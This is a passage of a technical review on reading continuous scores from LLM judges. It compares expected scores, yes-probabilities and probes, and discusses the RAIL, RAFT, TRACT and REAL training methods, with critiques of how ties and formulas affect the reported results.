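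| Judge | Conflicts: plain score | Conflicts: G-Eval style | Conflicts: TrustJudge | Non-transitive sets of five: baseline | Non-transitive sets of five: TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.65% | 29.50% | 29.15% | 54.69% | 17.76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73% | 25.31% | 23.75% | 37.03% | 8.46% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32% | 15.77% | 14.89% | 15.22% | 4.40% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 23.18% | 22.60% | 24.33% | 6.01% |

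Most of the reduction in conflicts comes simply from using probabilities. For Llama-3.1-70B, the G-Eval-style score accounts for 7.55 of the 8.43 percentage points, or about 90%. The share is between 74% and 95% for the other three judges. Part of this gain probably comes from removing random noise, because Wang and colleagues ran the judges at a temperature of 1.0, which makes their plain score a random draw from the distribution. The results do not show how greedy decoding would have compared.

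The ablation, which tests parts of the method separately, helps show where the rest of the gain comes from. For Llama-3.1-70B, conflicts were 17.08% with the softmax average on the five-point scale and 17.94% with the 100-point scale, compared with 14.89% for the full method. The softmax average also did worse than the G-Eval-style score, which had 15.77% conflicts, and the same was true for Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o. A breakdown by question type, also on the five-point scale but with three smaller judges, gave a similar result. Averaged over all judges and categories, conflicts were 23.32% for the plain score, 20.12% for the G-Eval-style score and 20.63% for TrustJudge's. The full method's small lead therefore seems to depend on the longer scale.

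In pairwise comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, adding the probabilities from both answer orders reduced the share of non-transitive sets of four answers from 7.23% to 1.94%, and the perplexity version reduced it to 2.18%. Adding probabilities worked better for three of the four judges in the ablation, and perplexity worked better for the fourth, GPT-3.5-Turbo.

TrustJudge did not make every judge consistent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length, had conflicts on 58.75% of pairs with plain scores and 49.28% with TrustJudge. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics had damaged its ability to judge, though one model is weak evidence for that. Conflicts were also common when judges rated factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately. In that setting, TrustJudge reduced Llama-3.1-70B's conflict rate from 52.20% to 41.47%.

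The gains in accuracy were much smaller than the gains in consistency. Wang and colleagues counted how often TrustJudge's score was closer to the reference label than the plain score was. On the five-point scale, it was closer for 51.77% of answers with Llama-3.1-70B, 50.31% with GPT-4o and only 45.41% with Llama-3.2-3B. On the 100-point scale, the four judges' figures ranged from 51.88% to 55.60%. In pairwise judging, agreement with the reference verdicts rose from 80.42% to 81.61% for Llama-3.1-70B, and by up to 6.85 points for the smaller judges.

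There is also some evidence that the finer scores help in training. Wang and colleagues used judges to select better and worse answers, then trained two models on the resulting pairs. GPT-4o judged the trained models. Selecting answers with TrustJudge's scores instead of plain five-point scores raised the win rate from 20.93% to 24.16% for a Llama model and from 15.09% to 18.76% for a Qwen model. With TrustJudge's scores, the Llama model's win rate was 16.21 points higher than before this training, but the paper's text mistakenly describes this as the gain over the five-point scores.

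### How ties affect the two ratios

Both ratios penalise ties, so a method can improve them by producing fewer ties. Suppose a judge gives both answers the same score in 20% of pairs, but prefers one answer when comparing them directly. Each of these pairs counts as a conflict. If a coin toss decides which answer gets the higher score, half of these pairs become consistent and the conflict ratio falls by 10 percentage points, although the scores contain no new information.

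This effect is large enough to matter for TrustJudge. The previous section showed that a judge that gives each of five scores equally often will tie 20% of random pairs. Breaking ties at random could therefore account for a fall as large as the 7.55 points that the G-Eval-style score achieved for Llama-3.1-70B, though it may not. Continuous scores also create conflicts, because two answers that tie in a pairwise comparison will seldom have exactly the same expected score. Wang and colleagues report neither a baseline that breaks ties at random nor a count of complete reversals alone, either of which would separate these effects.

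The same problem affects the non-transitivity ratio. Suppose X ties with Y, Y ties with Z, and X beats Z, which is a contradiction. If a coin toss decides each tie, only one of the four possible outcomes is a cycle, the one where Y beats X and Z beats Y. Random choices would thus remove three quarters of such contradictions, though they would also create some cycles among answers that had all tied with one another. The baseline is especially susceptible to this effect because it turns every disagreement between the two orders into a tie.

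Agreement with the pairwise reference verdicts has the same weakness. When the reference names a winner, a tie counts as wrong, so replacing ties with random guesses would raise agreement, because about half the guesses would be right. TrustJudge may well do better than guessing, since its sums use the strength of each preference, but we can't tell from the published ratios by how much.

### A softmax over probabilities

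Wang and colleagues introduce the softmax step because a judge may put some of its probability on tokens that are not scores. If it puts 90% on "4" and 10% on such a token, the G-Eval-style score is 4 × 0.90 = 3.6, even though 4 is the only score with any probability. The simple correction is to divide each score's probability by the total for all scores, which gives 4.

The printed formula and the paper's pseudocode instead apply the exponential function to the probabilities themselves and then normalise the results. The accompanying text mentions converting the probabilities to logits first. If that meant taking logarithms, the softmax would amount to the simple correction of dividing each probability by their sum, but no logarithm appears in the formula.

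Taken literally, the formula pulls every score towards the middle. The exponential of a probability lies between 1 and 2.72, so on a five-point scale a judge that is certain of 5 receives an average of 3.51, and one that is certain of 1 receives 2.49. On a scale from 1 to 100, all averages fall between 49.7 and 51.3. The formula can also change the ranking. A judge that is certain of 4 has an ordinary expected score of 4.00, and one that puts 45% on 3 and 55% on 5 has 4.10. The formula gives them 3.26 and 3.23, which reverses their order.

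The reported entropies suggest that some flattening of this kind occurred in the experiments. On the five-point scale, the softmax raised average entropy from 0.57 to 1.57 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.49 to 1.63 for Llama-3.1-70B. If the score tokens held nearly all the probability, the simple correction would have left entropy almost unchanged. With natural logarithms, the printed formula gives entropies between 1.50 and 1.61 for five scores. The 8B result falls within that range but the 70B result is slightly above it, so the experiments may have used a variant of the formula. The information-loss theorem is unaffected because its proof uses the ordinary expected score.

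The formula for converting scores back to the five-point range has a smaller flaw. It multiplies by the ratio of the two ranges but does not shift the result, so a score of 100 on a 1–100 scale becomes 4.04 instead of 5. This does not change the order of the answers, but it would affect any comparison with reference scores. Dividing the probabilities by their sum and mapping the ends of one scale onto the ends of the other avoids both problems when computing an expected score.

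### Consistent errors

A judge that scored every answer by its word count and always chose the longer of two answers would pass every test in this section without checking whether the answers were correct. Its scores would never vary between runs, its choices would always match its scores, and its preferences would contain no cycles.

Real judges can also be consistent but inaccurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B score 300 answers three times each, on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Yet the Pearson correlation with the average score of nine human raters was only 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen. Llama scored answers 23.04 points too high on average, compared with 9.54 points for Qwen.

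The human raters agreed closely, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so disagreement among them cannot explain the judges' poor results. The study is small, and all the answers came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is far weaker than the models developers now evaluate. The results also varied by subject. On mathematics, the correlation with the human ratings was 0.026 for Llama and 0.506 for Qwen. A second judge would have been a misleading check, because the two judges' scores correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.531, than either judge's did with the human ratings.

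## Reading a continuous score from an existing judge

A user can get a continuous score from a judge without retraining it. If the judge's token probabilities are available, the user can compute the expected score from them, or ask the judge whether an answer is good and take the probability of "yes". A user who sees only the judge's text can average several sampled scores. A user with access to the judge's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, can train a linear probe, a small classifier, on them.

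### Four readouts and their costs

| Readout | Formula | Cost per answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | sum of k × p(k) over all scores k | one call, one output token | probabilities of the score tokens |
| Yes-probability | p("yes") | one call, one output token | probability of one token |
| Average of n samples | (s₁ + s₂ + ... + sₙ) / n | n calls | written scores only |
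| Linear probe | w · z + b | one pass through the model, plus training the probe once | activations z, so normally the model's weights |

The expected score is the best number to report if the aim is a small squared error. Suppose a human rating Y really followed the judge's score distribution. Reporting a score s would then give an average squared error of

Var(Y) + (s − E[Y])²

which is smallest when s is the expected score, E[Y]. The mode score is best for a different aim, matching the rating exactly as often as possible. Zhang and colleagues credit the use of this rule with language models to Lukasik and colleagues, who published it in 2024. The argument gives no guarantee when the judge's distribution differs from that of the raters.

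The yes-probability is the expected score when "no" counts as 0 and "yes" as 1. Girrbach and colleagues use a prompt that defines a good answer as relevant, helpful, factually correct and safe, among other things, and tells the judge to reply with one token. The yes-probability therefore measures how sure the judge is that an answer meets this definition, not how good the answer is. A judge may be almost certain that both an adequate answer and an excellent one are good. In their tests, most yes-probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

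Averaging sampled scores approximates the expected score, but the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples. Answers A and B from the first section have expected scores of 4.25 and 3.60, so with ten samples each, A would have the higher average about 98% of the time. If the expected scores differed by only 0.1, it would take about 330 samples per answer for the gap to be twice its standard error. The temperature also has to be 1, because a lower setting makes the most likely score more probable and moves the average towards it.

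A linear probe needs training, although the judge itself does not change. Girrbach and colleagues give the judge a scoring prompt and record z, the activations of one layer at the position where the rating would come next. They then fit the weights w and b to answers with a label y, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad. With g = w · z + b, the loss for one answer is

log(1 + exp(g)) − y × g

One set of labels came from Tülu, a preference dataset annotated by GPT-4. Another set required no annotation, since Girrbach and colleagues labelled answers from stronger models as good and answers from weaker models as bad. The risk is that a probe trained on these labels learns to recognise the stronger models' style. The researchers also saw considerable variation between training runs, and found human preference votes from the website LMArena too weak a signal to be useful.

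### Hidden token probabilities

When a provider hides token probabilities, a user cannot compute the expected score or the yes-probability directly. Such a provider is unlikely to expose activations either, so the user has to estimate these values by sampling the judge repeatedly. Sampling works reasonably well for scores on a scale but poorly for yes-or-no questions. If the true yes-probabilities of two answers are 0.97 and 0.99, ten samples will all be "yes" 74% of the time for the first and 90% of the time for the second, so most comparisons end in a tie.

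Partial access to token probabilities is much less of a problem. If a provider returns only the most likely tokens and the missing scores have a combined probability of 1%, the expected score on a 1–5 scale is off by at most 0.04.

A user who draws repeated samples should also keep all the votes, not just the majority verdict. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) proposes a calibration method that uses the full distribution of votes, because a narrow split is different from a strong consensus.

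### From G-Eval to ALMA

G-Eval, which Yang Liu and colleagues published in 2023, was an early judge that reported the expected score. Wang, Zhang and Choi list it among several works that noted the benefits of the expected score without comparing it with the mode. In 2024, other researchers compared the two on tasks such as scoring summaries and dialogues, and the expected score did better.

Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) reported a much larger effect in *ALMA*. They wanted to turn a pretrained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters into a useful assistant using only 9,000 labelled examples, 4,000 of them for training the judge. For these 4,000, human annotators had rated two answers to each of 2,000 prompts from 0 (unusable) to 10 (outstanding). They tested the judge on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The same fine-tuned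 judge was 66.9% accurate with whole-number scores and 84.6% accurate with expected scores. Further training on the judge's own scores for 20,000 synthetic answers added only 1.7 points.

As with TrustJudge's pairwise results, part of this gain may come from how ties are counted. If a judge ties 30% of pairs, counting ties as wrong instead of half right lowers its accuracy by 15 points. Wang, Zhang and Choi gave ties half credit and found a gain of 7.1 points on RewardBench for another Llama judge of the same size.

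Ties were a concern because ALMA sampled 200 answers for each prompt and trained on the one with the highest score. With only 11 whole-number scores, at least 19 of the 200 answers must share a score. Measured by a separate reward model, the selected answers kept improving as the number of samples rose to 200, which is hard to achieve if the judge can't separate the best candidates.

### The expected score against the mode score

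Wang, Zhang and Choi made the most systematic comparison. In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, four judges rated answers from 1 to 9, scored two answers in one prompt, or chose between two answers. The test data were RewardBench and the 1,132 MT-Bench comparisons on which the human raters were unanimous. The expected score was more accurate than the mode score in 92 of 120 cases. In the revised version, from November 2025, it was more accurate in 42 of 48.

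The table shows pointwise accuracy on RewardBench from the first version, with and without a brief explanation before the score.

| Judge | Explanation: mode | Explanation: expected | No explanation: mode | No explanation: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

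Nearly all of the improvement comes from ties. When GPT-4o gave no explanation, its mode scores tied on 17% of pairs. Its expected scores picked the right answer in 72% of those, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Breaking these ties therefore accounts for 0.17 × 22, or 3.7 of the 4.0 points gained. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives about 6.7 of the 7.1 points. When the mode scores did not tie, the two readouts were about equally accurate. The probabilities that greedy decoding discards therefore contain information about which answer is better, at least for these judges.

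The expected score did not always help. When Prometheus-2 chose between two MT-Bench answers without writing an explanation, its accuracy was 43.0% with the mode and 33.4% with the expected score, both worse than guessing. When a judge's distribution is misleading, using the expected score can evidently do more harm than using the mode.

Someone who needs whole-number scores can avoid most ties by computing the expected score on a long scale and then rounding it. On a 99-point scale, the rounded score tied on 3% of pairs for GPT-4o and 7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Its accuracy was 86.5% for GPT-4o and 78.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, both within two percentage points of the unrounded results on the nine-point scale.

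### Risk-averse scores

The expected score ignores how uncertain the judge is, so Wang, Zhang and Choi also tested rules that penalise the chance of a low score. Their risk-averse mean first subtracts the lower semi-deviation, which measures only the spread below the expected score:

risk-averse score = E[X] − √E[max(E[X] − X, 0)²]

An answer that is certainly a 4 keeps its score, but one equally likely to be a 3 or a 5 falls from 4 to 4 − √0.5, or 3.29. A cruder rule takes the 1st percentile of the distribution, which is the lowest score if the judge gives that score at least a 1% chance. This rule gives answer A a 3 and answer B a 2.

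The risk-averse mean improved only slightly on the ordinary expected score. On the nine-point scale, without explanations, it raised RewardBench accuracy from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. On MT-Bench it gained 0.2 points for GPT-4o and lost 0.1 for Llama. The 1st percentile showed a larger advantage over other whole-number rules. With Llama on MT-Bench, it reached 79.2%, compared with 73.9% for the median and 71.9% for the mode. Some of that advantage may come from having fewer ties than the mode (23% against 35% for Llama on RewardBench) rather than from caution.

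Two other continuous rules compare the distributions without reducing each to an average. On RewardBench, they scored within half a point of the expected score for both judges. Which continuous readout is used seems to matter much less than using one instead of the mode.

### How explanations narrow the distribution

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the judge to reason before it scores, reduces the benefit of using the expected score instead of the mode. In the table above, the expected score beats the mode by an average of 7.4 points without an explanation, but by only 2.3 points with one. Wang, Zhang and Choi attribute this to sharpening, meaning that the reasoning narrows the judge's score distribution. Once the judge has written that an answer omits a key step, for example, it puts nearly all its probability on one score. On RewardBench, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's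 score distribution was 0.82 points on the nine-point scale without an explanation and 0.31 with one. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.81 to 0.48.

The judge's uncertainty has not necessarily gone away. If it writes an explanation c before a score X, the total variance of its scores is

Var(X) = E[Var(X | c)] + Var(E[X | c])

The first term is the average spread that remains after an explanation. The second is the variation between explanations, which a user can't see after generating only one. Recovering it requires generating several explanations and averaging their expected scores. Yasunaga and colleagues thought this took too much computation for ALMA, so they had their judge score directly, which in their tests worked about as well as reasoning first.

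Averaging over extra explanations may also add little. For a judge that Zhang and colleagues had trained to give accurate expected scores, averaging over four explanations instead of one raised the Pearson correlation with the reference labels from 0.679 to 0.681, and averaging over ten brought no further gain.

Explanations were more useful when small models chose between two answers. Without an explanation, the accuracy of probability-based choices on RewardBench fell from 74.2% to 68.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 69.7% to 48.8% for Prometheus-2, while GPT-4o's rose from 88.6% to 90.5%. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that comparing two answers is harder for a model, so a weak judge gains more from reasoning than it loses through sharpening. The small judges recovered much of the lost accuracy when they gave each answer a score within the same prompt. All of these explanations were brief, and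 the results may not apply to newer models trained to reason at length.

### Yes-probabilities and probes on ten benchmarks

Girrbach and colleagues compared the readouts on ten sets of answer pairs labelled with preferences from people or GPT-4. The written scores in the table run from 1 to 10, and the researchers broke ties between them at random. They trained probes for only three judges because extracting activations takes a lot of compute. The figures are average accuracies, and the probe figures are for the version trained on Tülu.

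| Judge | Written score | Expected score | Yes-probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 | – |
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.80 | – |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.80 | – |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.73 |

The expected score was the best or joint best readout for Selene-1, Llama and Phi-4, and the worst for all three Qwen models. The yes-probability was less accurate than the written score for Llama and Selene-1 but 4 or 5 points more accurate for the Qwen models. The probes were as accurate as the best of the other readouts for Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B, and 7 points more accurate than the written scores for Prometheus-2.

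In these comparisons, the judge writes feedback before giving a written score but is prompted for the rating alone when the expected score is computed, so some of the gain may come from dropping the feedback. The printed prompt for the ten-point scale also specifies an integer between 1 and 5, although its rubric goes up to 10. The judges often averaged above 8, so they evidently used the longer scale, but the contradiction could have made their written scores less accurate.

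Some results for individual benchmarks also appear to be in the wrong columns. As printed, the Phi-4 and Qwen3 probes reach 0.88 to 0.90 on JudgeBench, where no other readout exceeds 0.75 except written scores on a five-point scale. They also reach 0.84 to 0.87 on MT-Bench, where the other readouts for these two judges stay below 0.75. The rows for the probes and the five-point scale probably list the benchmarks in a different order from the column headings. Reordering the values in those rows brings them into line with the rest of the table and puts these probes at 0.67 to 0.69 on JudgeBench and 0.64 to 0.67 on MT-Bench, without changing the averages.

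Girrbach and colleagues also tested whether the scores could rank many answers to one prompt, as best-of-n selection requires. They took answers from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts and compared each judge's ranking with one from GPT-5-Mini, so the reference labels again came from a model. The expected score raised the Spearman correlation from 0.30 to 0.45 for Llama, from 0.40 to 0.48 for Selene-1 and from 0.38 to 0.42 for Phi-4. Probes trained on Tülu reached 0.43 for Phi-4 and 0.46 for Qwen3 14B, but the test prompts also came from Tülu. Probes trained on strong and weak models' answers reached only 0.33 and 0.37, below the correlations for the same judges' written scores.

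### When the next token is not the score

Random guesses would have been right half the time, so Prometheus-2's accuracy of zero means that the readout returned no usable scores, not that the model cannot judge. Girrbach and colleagues report that Prometheus-2, which normally writes feedback first, does not follow a prompt that asks for the rating immediately. This presumably leaves almost no probability on the score tokens. With different prompts, Wang, Zhang and Choi got expected scores from the same model that were right on 75.2% of RewardBench pairs.

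Girrbach and colleagues attribute the Qwen results to poorly calibrated probabilities. That may be right, but poor calibration alone would not normally reverse a ranking, and the scores were sometimes worse than random. Qwen3 32B was right on only 39% of JudgeBench pairs, and Qwen3 14B's rankings had a correlation of −0.15 with the reference.

Expected scores could be wrong for Qwen models because their tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, breaks numbers into single digits. A score of 10 starts with the token "1", so a readout that looks only at the next token would count it as a score of 1. Suppose a judge puts 60% on 9 and 40% on 10. The expected score should be 9.4, but this readout gives 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.8, which is lower than the score of an answer that is certainly an 8. This error would lower the scores of the best answers most. Llama 3.3 and Phi-4 have a single token for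 "10", and their expected scores worked well. Expected scores also worked for Qwen3-8B in Zhang and colleagues' tests, which read only the digits 0 to 9. Using them raised its average Spearman correlation from 47.4 to 48.8.

Summing the probabilities of the score tokens before using them would reveal the problem with Prometheus-2, because the total would be close to zero. This check would not detect a 10 misread as a 1, since "1" is a valid score, but a scale that ends at 9 avoids that error.

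### Higher Pearson and lower Kendall correlation

Zhang and colleagues also compared Prometheus-2's written scores with its expected scores, this time reading the distribution after the judge wrote its feedback. Correlations are multiplied by 100.

| Test set | Pearson: written | Pearson: expected | Kendall: written | Kendall: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback Bench | 84.5 | 85.3 | 76.5 | 72.9 |
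| FLASK | 51.2 | 52.5 | 40.5 | 39.2 |
| Vicuna Bench | 48.8 | 51.0 | 41.1 | 40.3 |
| MT-Bench | 51.9 | 53.8 | 39.2 | 38.9 |
| Average | 59.1 | 60.7 | 49.3 | 47.8 |

Average Spearman correlation also rose, from 57.6 to 59.8. Zhang and colleagues call the expected score a "free lunch" for Pearson and Spearman correlation, but Kendall correlation fell on all four test sets.

Ties can produce this result without a single new mistake. The tau-b version of Kendall correlation is

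(C − D) / √[(N − J) × (N − L)]

where N is the number of answer pairs, C and D are the numbers in the same and in opposite order, J is the number that the judge ties and L is the number tied in the reference labels. When two answers have the same label, a judge that separates them adds nothing to C or D. But J gets smaller, so the divisor grows and the coefficient falls. Take six answers:

| Answer | Reference label | Written score | Expected score |
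|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 3 | 3.1 |
| Q | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 3.8 |
| S | 4 | 4 | 4.1 |
| T | 5 | 5 | 4.7 |
| U | 5 | 5 | 4.9 |

Both readouts put all 12 pairs with different labels in the right order. The expected score is closer to the label for Q, the one answer the judge got wrong, and Pearson correlation rises from 0.956 to 0.973. But the expected score also separates R from S and T from U, so tau-b falls from 12/√(13 × 12) = 0.961 to 12/√(15 × 12) = 0.894, the highest value any score without ties could reach on these labels. Spearman correlation also falls here, though by less than half as much. It rose in Zhang and colleagues' data, perhaps because the expected score improved the order of enough differently rated answers to outweigh the effect of separating ties.

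The plain version of Kendall correlation would be 12/15 for both readouts, so this explanation works only if Zhang and colleagues used tau-b or something similar. Their results suggest that they did, because the plain version could not exceed 80 on labels spread evenly over five scores, and their best judges reach about 86 on Feedback Bench. The explanation also fits the differences between test sets. Kendall correlation fell by 3.6 points on Feedback Bench, where whole-number labels make ties common, but by only 0.3 to 1.3 points on the other three, whose labels are averages of several ratings. Counting the pairs of differently rated answers that each readout puts in the wrong order would show whether the expected score had also introduced real errors.

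## Training a judge to reduce numeric error

If a judge's probabilities are poor, a score averaged from them will be poor too, so changing the readout won't fix the judge. A developer with access to the judge's weights can fine-tune it instead, but the standard loss treats score tokens like any other words. Four methods, RAIL, RAFT, TRACT and REAL, use the score's numeric value first in the readout, then in the loss, and then in training the explanation. Michal Lukasik of Google Research is an author of all four papers, so their results are not independent.

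### Cross-entropy loss and distance

Suppose the reference label is 5 and two judges each put 40% of their probability on it. One judge puts the remaining 60% on 4, and the other puts it on 1.

| Remaining 60% | Cross-entropy loss | Expected score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| on 4 | 0.916 | 4.4 | 0.36 |
| on 1 | 0.916 | 2.6 | 5.76 |

Cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.4 for both, although the second judge's expected score is four times as far from the label.

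The choice of loss also affects how strongly training corrects each judge. Training changes each logit z(k) according to the slope of the loss. Write ŷ for the expected score and y* for the label. The slopes are

cross-entropy: p(k) − 1 if k is the label, and p(k) otherwise

squared error: 2 × (ŷ − y*) × p(k) × (k − ŷ)

For the logit of "5", the cross-entropy slope is −0.6 for both judges. The squared-error slope is −0.29 for the judge that favours 4 and −4.61 for the judge that favours 1, which is 16 times as steep.

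Squared error can be zero even when the judge gives the correct score no probability. If the label is 4, for example, a judge that is evenly split between 3 and 5 has a mean score of 4, so its squared error is zero. Partly for this reason, TRACT and REAL keep a cross-entropy term alongside the squared error.

### RAIL: matching the readout to the error measure

In *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) left the model unchanged and worked out which number to report for a given measure of error. Their method, RAIL, includes the previous section's rules for squared error and exact matches. In one of their examples, a model rates a misspelt product review, "This keybord is suitable for fast typers", and gives one star a probability of 0.3, three stars 0.3 and five stars 0.4. If the true rating has those probabilities, the candidate answers compare as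 follows.

| Reported rating | Chance of an exact match | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (mode) | 40% | 1.80 | 6.00 |
| 3 (median) | 30% | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| 3.2 (expected score) | 0% | 1.44 | 2.76 |

Each readout is best on one measure. The expected score is also best for ranking items if the penalty for putting two of them in the wrong order is the difference between their labels.

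RAIL reduced error slightly with Google's PaLM-2 models. On human ratings of sentence similarity, the root mean squared error (RMSE) fell from 1.078 to 1.028 for the smallest model and from 0.628 to 0.610 for the largest. On Amazon reviews, the average absolute error for the same two models fell from 0.495 to 0.474 and from 0.294 to 0.291. Lukasik and colleagues note that the benefit shrinks as models grow, sometimes because larger models spread their probability less widely. The error figures come from 16 samples per item, with more weight on the likelier ones, so they do not measure the effect of a plain average.

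### RAFT: training on the expected score

*Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Lukasik, Meng and colleagues, 2025) brings the expected score into training. Its method, RAFT, computes the expected score from the model's probabilities for the digits 1 to 5 at the position where the score should appear. The loss is the squared difference between the expected score and the label. Training needs no sampling, because the expected score is a smooth function of the model's probabilities.

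In principle, training with cross-entropy can also produce the best possible score. With enough data and a flexible enough model, it recovers the true distribution of labels, and the average of that distribution is the best score. The argument for RAFT therefore concerns models that fit imperfectly. Lukasik and colleagues consider scores from 0 to N and a model whose distribution differs from the true one by at most ε in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. They prove that the expected score can still have a squared error of (N/4)² × ε. With ε = 0.1, this is an error of about 8% of the scale. The mode can be off by half the scale even when the distribution is exactly right, for example when half the raters choose 0 and half choose N. Both are worst cases constructed for the proof.

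Experiments with Google's Gemma-2 models give a better idea of the typical difference. The table shows the RMSE for star ratings of wireless products and for sentence similarity. The scalar head is an extra output layer that returns a number directly.

| Training and readout | Reviews, 2B | Reviews, 9B | Similarity, 2B | Similarity, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, written score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.10 | 1.37 |
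| No fine-tuning, expected score | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.05 | 1.29 |
| Cross-entropy, written score | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Cross-entropy, expected score | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Squared error, scalar head | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Squared error, RAFT | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

On the reviews, RAFT's error is 30% to 48% lower than that of the expected score after cross-entropy training. On sentence similarity, it is only 4% to 5% lower. The scalar head does almost as well as RAFT throughout, so most of the gain on reviews seems to come from the squared-error loss they share.

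The cross-entropy baseline may be weaker than it needs to be. On music reviews, the RMSE of the 9B model's written scores averaged 0.83 across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35, which suggests unstable training. *Decoding-Based Regression* (Song and Bahri, 2025) found that, on standard regression tasks, output modules trained with ordinary cross-entropy to write numbers token by token matched heads that return a single number.

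RAFT can train a judge to predict fractional labels using whole-number tokens. For a label of 3.7, the judge can put 30% on 3 and 70% on 4, or 32.5% on 1 and 67.5% on 5. Both distributions average 3.7, so the loss is zero either way. A developer who trains with squared error alone can therefore no longer treat the spread of the distribution as a measure of the judge's uncertainty.

A similar loss averages the squared errors of the individual scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of squaring the error of the expected score. As with sampled scores, this adds the variance of the score distribution, so the loss penalises any spread. With a label of 3.7, a 30–70 split between 3 and 4 has a loss of 0.21, while certainty on 4 has a loss of 0.09. Training therefore pushes the model to put all its probability on the nearest whole number, and the expected score loses its fraction. When Lukasik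 and colleagues compared the two losses on sentence similarity, the RMSE was 0.98 with this version and 0.40 with RAFT.

### TRACT: adding explanations

RAFT's models give a number and no reasons. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, trained judges to write an explanation s and then a score, with the loss

λ × (ŷ(x, s) − y*)² − log p(s, y* | x)

where x is the prompt and λ, normally 1, sets the weight of the squared error. The logarithm is ordinary cross-entropy on the explanation and the score token. Training has two stages:

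1. The developer fine-tunes a starting model on the Feedback Collection, the roughly 100,000 answers behind Prometheus, with GPT-4's explanations and scores.
2. The resulting judge writes its own explanation for each training answer. The developer discards its scores, attaches GPT-4's original ones, and uses this new dataset to fine-tune a fresh copy of the starting model with the same loss.

In the first stage, the judge trains on GPT-4's explanations, but in use it scores from its own. The second stage addresses this mismatch. On the training answers, the first-stage judge had an RMSE of 0.12 with GPT-4's explanations but 0.63 with its own. GPT-4 probably had the intended score in its prompt when it wrote the explanations, so they may nearly reveal the score. Chiang and colleagues describe the problem as memorisation of the training explanations. After the second stage, the RMSE was 0.45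 with either the training explanations or newly generated ones.

Their ablation on Mistral-7B shows how the parts interact. The figures are Pearson correlations with the reference labels, averaged over four benchmarks and multiplied by 100.

| Training explanations | Loss on the score | Readout | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | cross-entropy | written | 48.8 |
| None | squared error (RAFT) | expected | 62.3 |
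| GPT-4's | cross-entropy | written | 55.7 |
| GPT-4's | both | expected | 55.6 |
| The judge's own | cross-entropy | written | 52.1 |
| The judge's own | cross-entropy | expected | 61.7 |
| The judge's own | both (TRACT) | expected | 65.0 |

With the judge's own explanations, switching from the written to the expected score added 9.6 points, and adding squared error to the loss added another 3.3. The readout thus mattered more than the loss, although part of its gain came from removing noise, since the written scores were sampled at a temperature of 1. With GPT-4's explanations, the new loss and readout together brought no improvement. TRACT writes an explanation every time, but it beat RAFT without explanations by only 2.7 points, and by 3.3 when Chiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B.

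The results are also fairly sensitive to the training recipe. Starting the second stage from the first-stage judge, instead of a fresh copy, lowered the average to 51.5. When the researchers trained with cross-entropy first and then with squared error alone, the judge began to write incoherent explanations. It also often left out the fixed phrase that marks where the score comes, so the score could not be read reliably.

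### REAL: rewarding useful explanations

TRACT trains on every explanation the first-stage judge writes, even those that lead to inaccurate scores. REAL (Zhang et al., ICML 2026) instead has the judge write several explanations of the same answer, then uses reinforcement learning to make those that lead to accurate scores more likely.

For a prompt x and an explanation c, the reward is

r(θ, x, c) = −(ŷ(x, c) − y*)² + λ × log π(y* | x, c)

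Here θ stands for the judge's parameters and π for the probabilities the judge computes with them. In most reinforcement learning for language models, the reward doesn't depend on the model's parameters, for example 1 point if the written score equals the label. Changing the parameters changes which texts the model writes, but not the reward for a given text. In REAL, the reward for the same explanation changes during training because both terms of the reward contain the judge's own probabilities. The usual gradient formula omits this effect.

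The full gradient follows from the product rule. The average reward for a prompt is a sum over all possible explanations:

J(θ) = Σ π(c | x) × r(θ, x, c)

Both factors depend on θ, so

∇J = Σ [∇π(c | x) × r(θ, x, c) + π(c | x) × ∇r(θ, x, c)]

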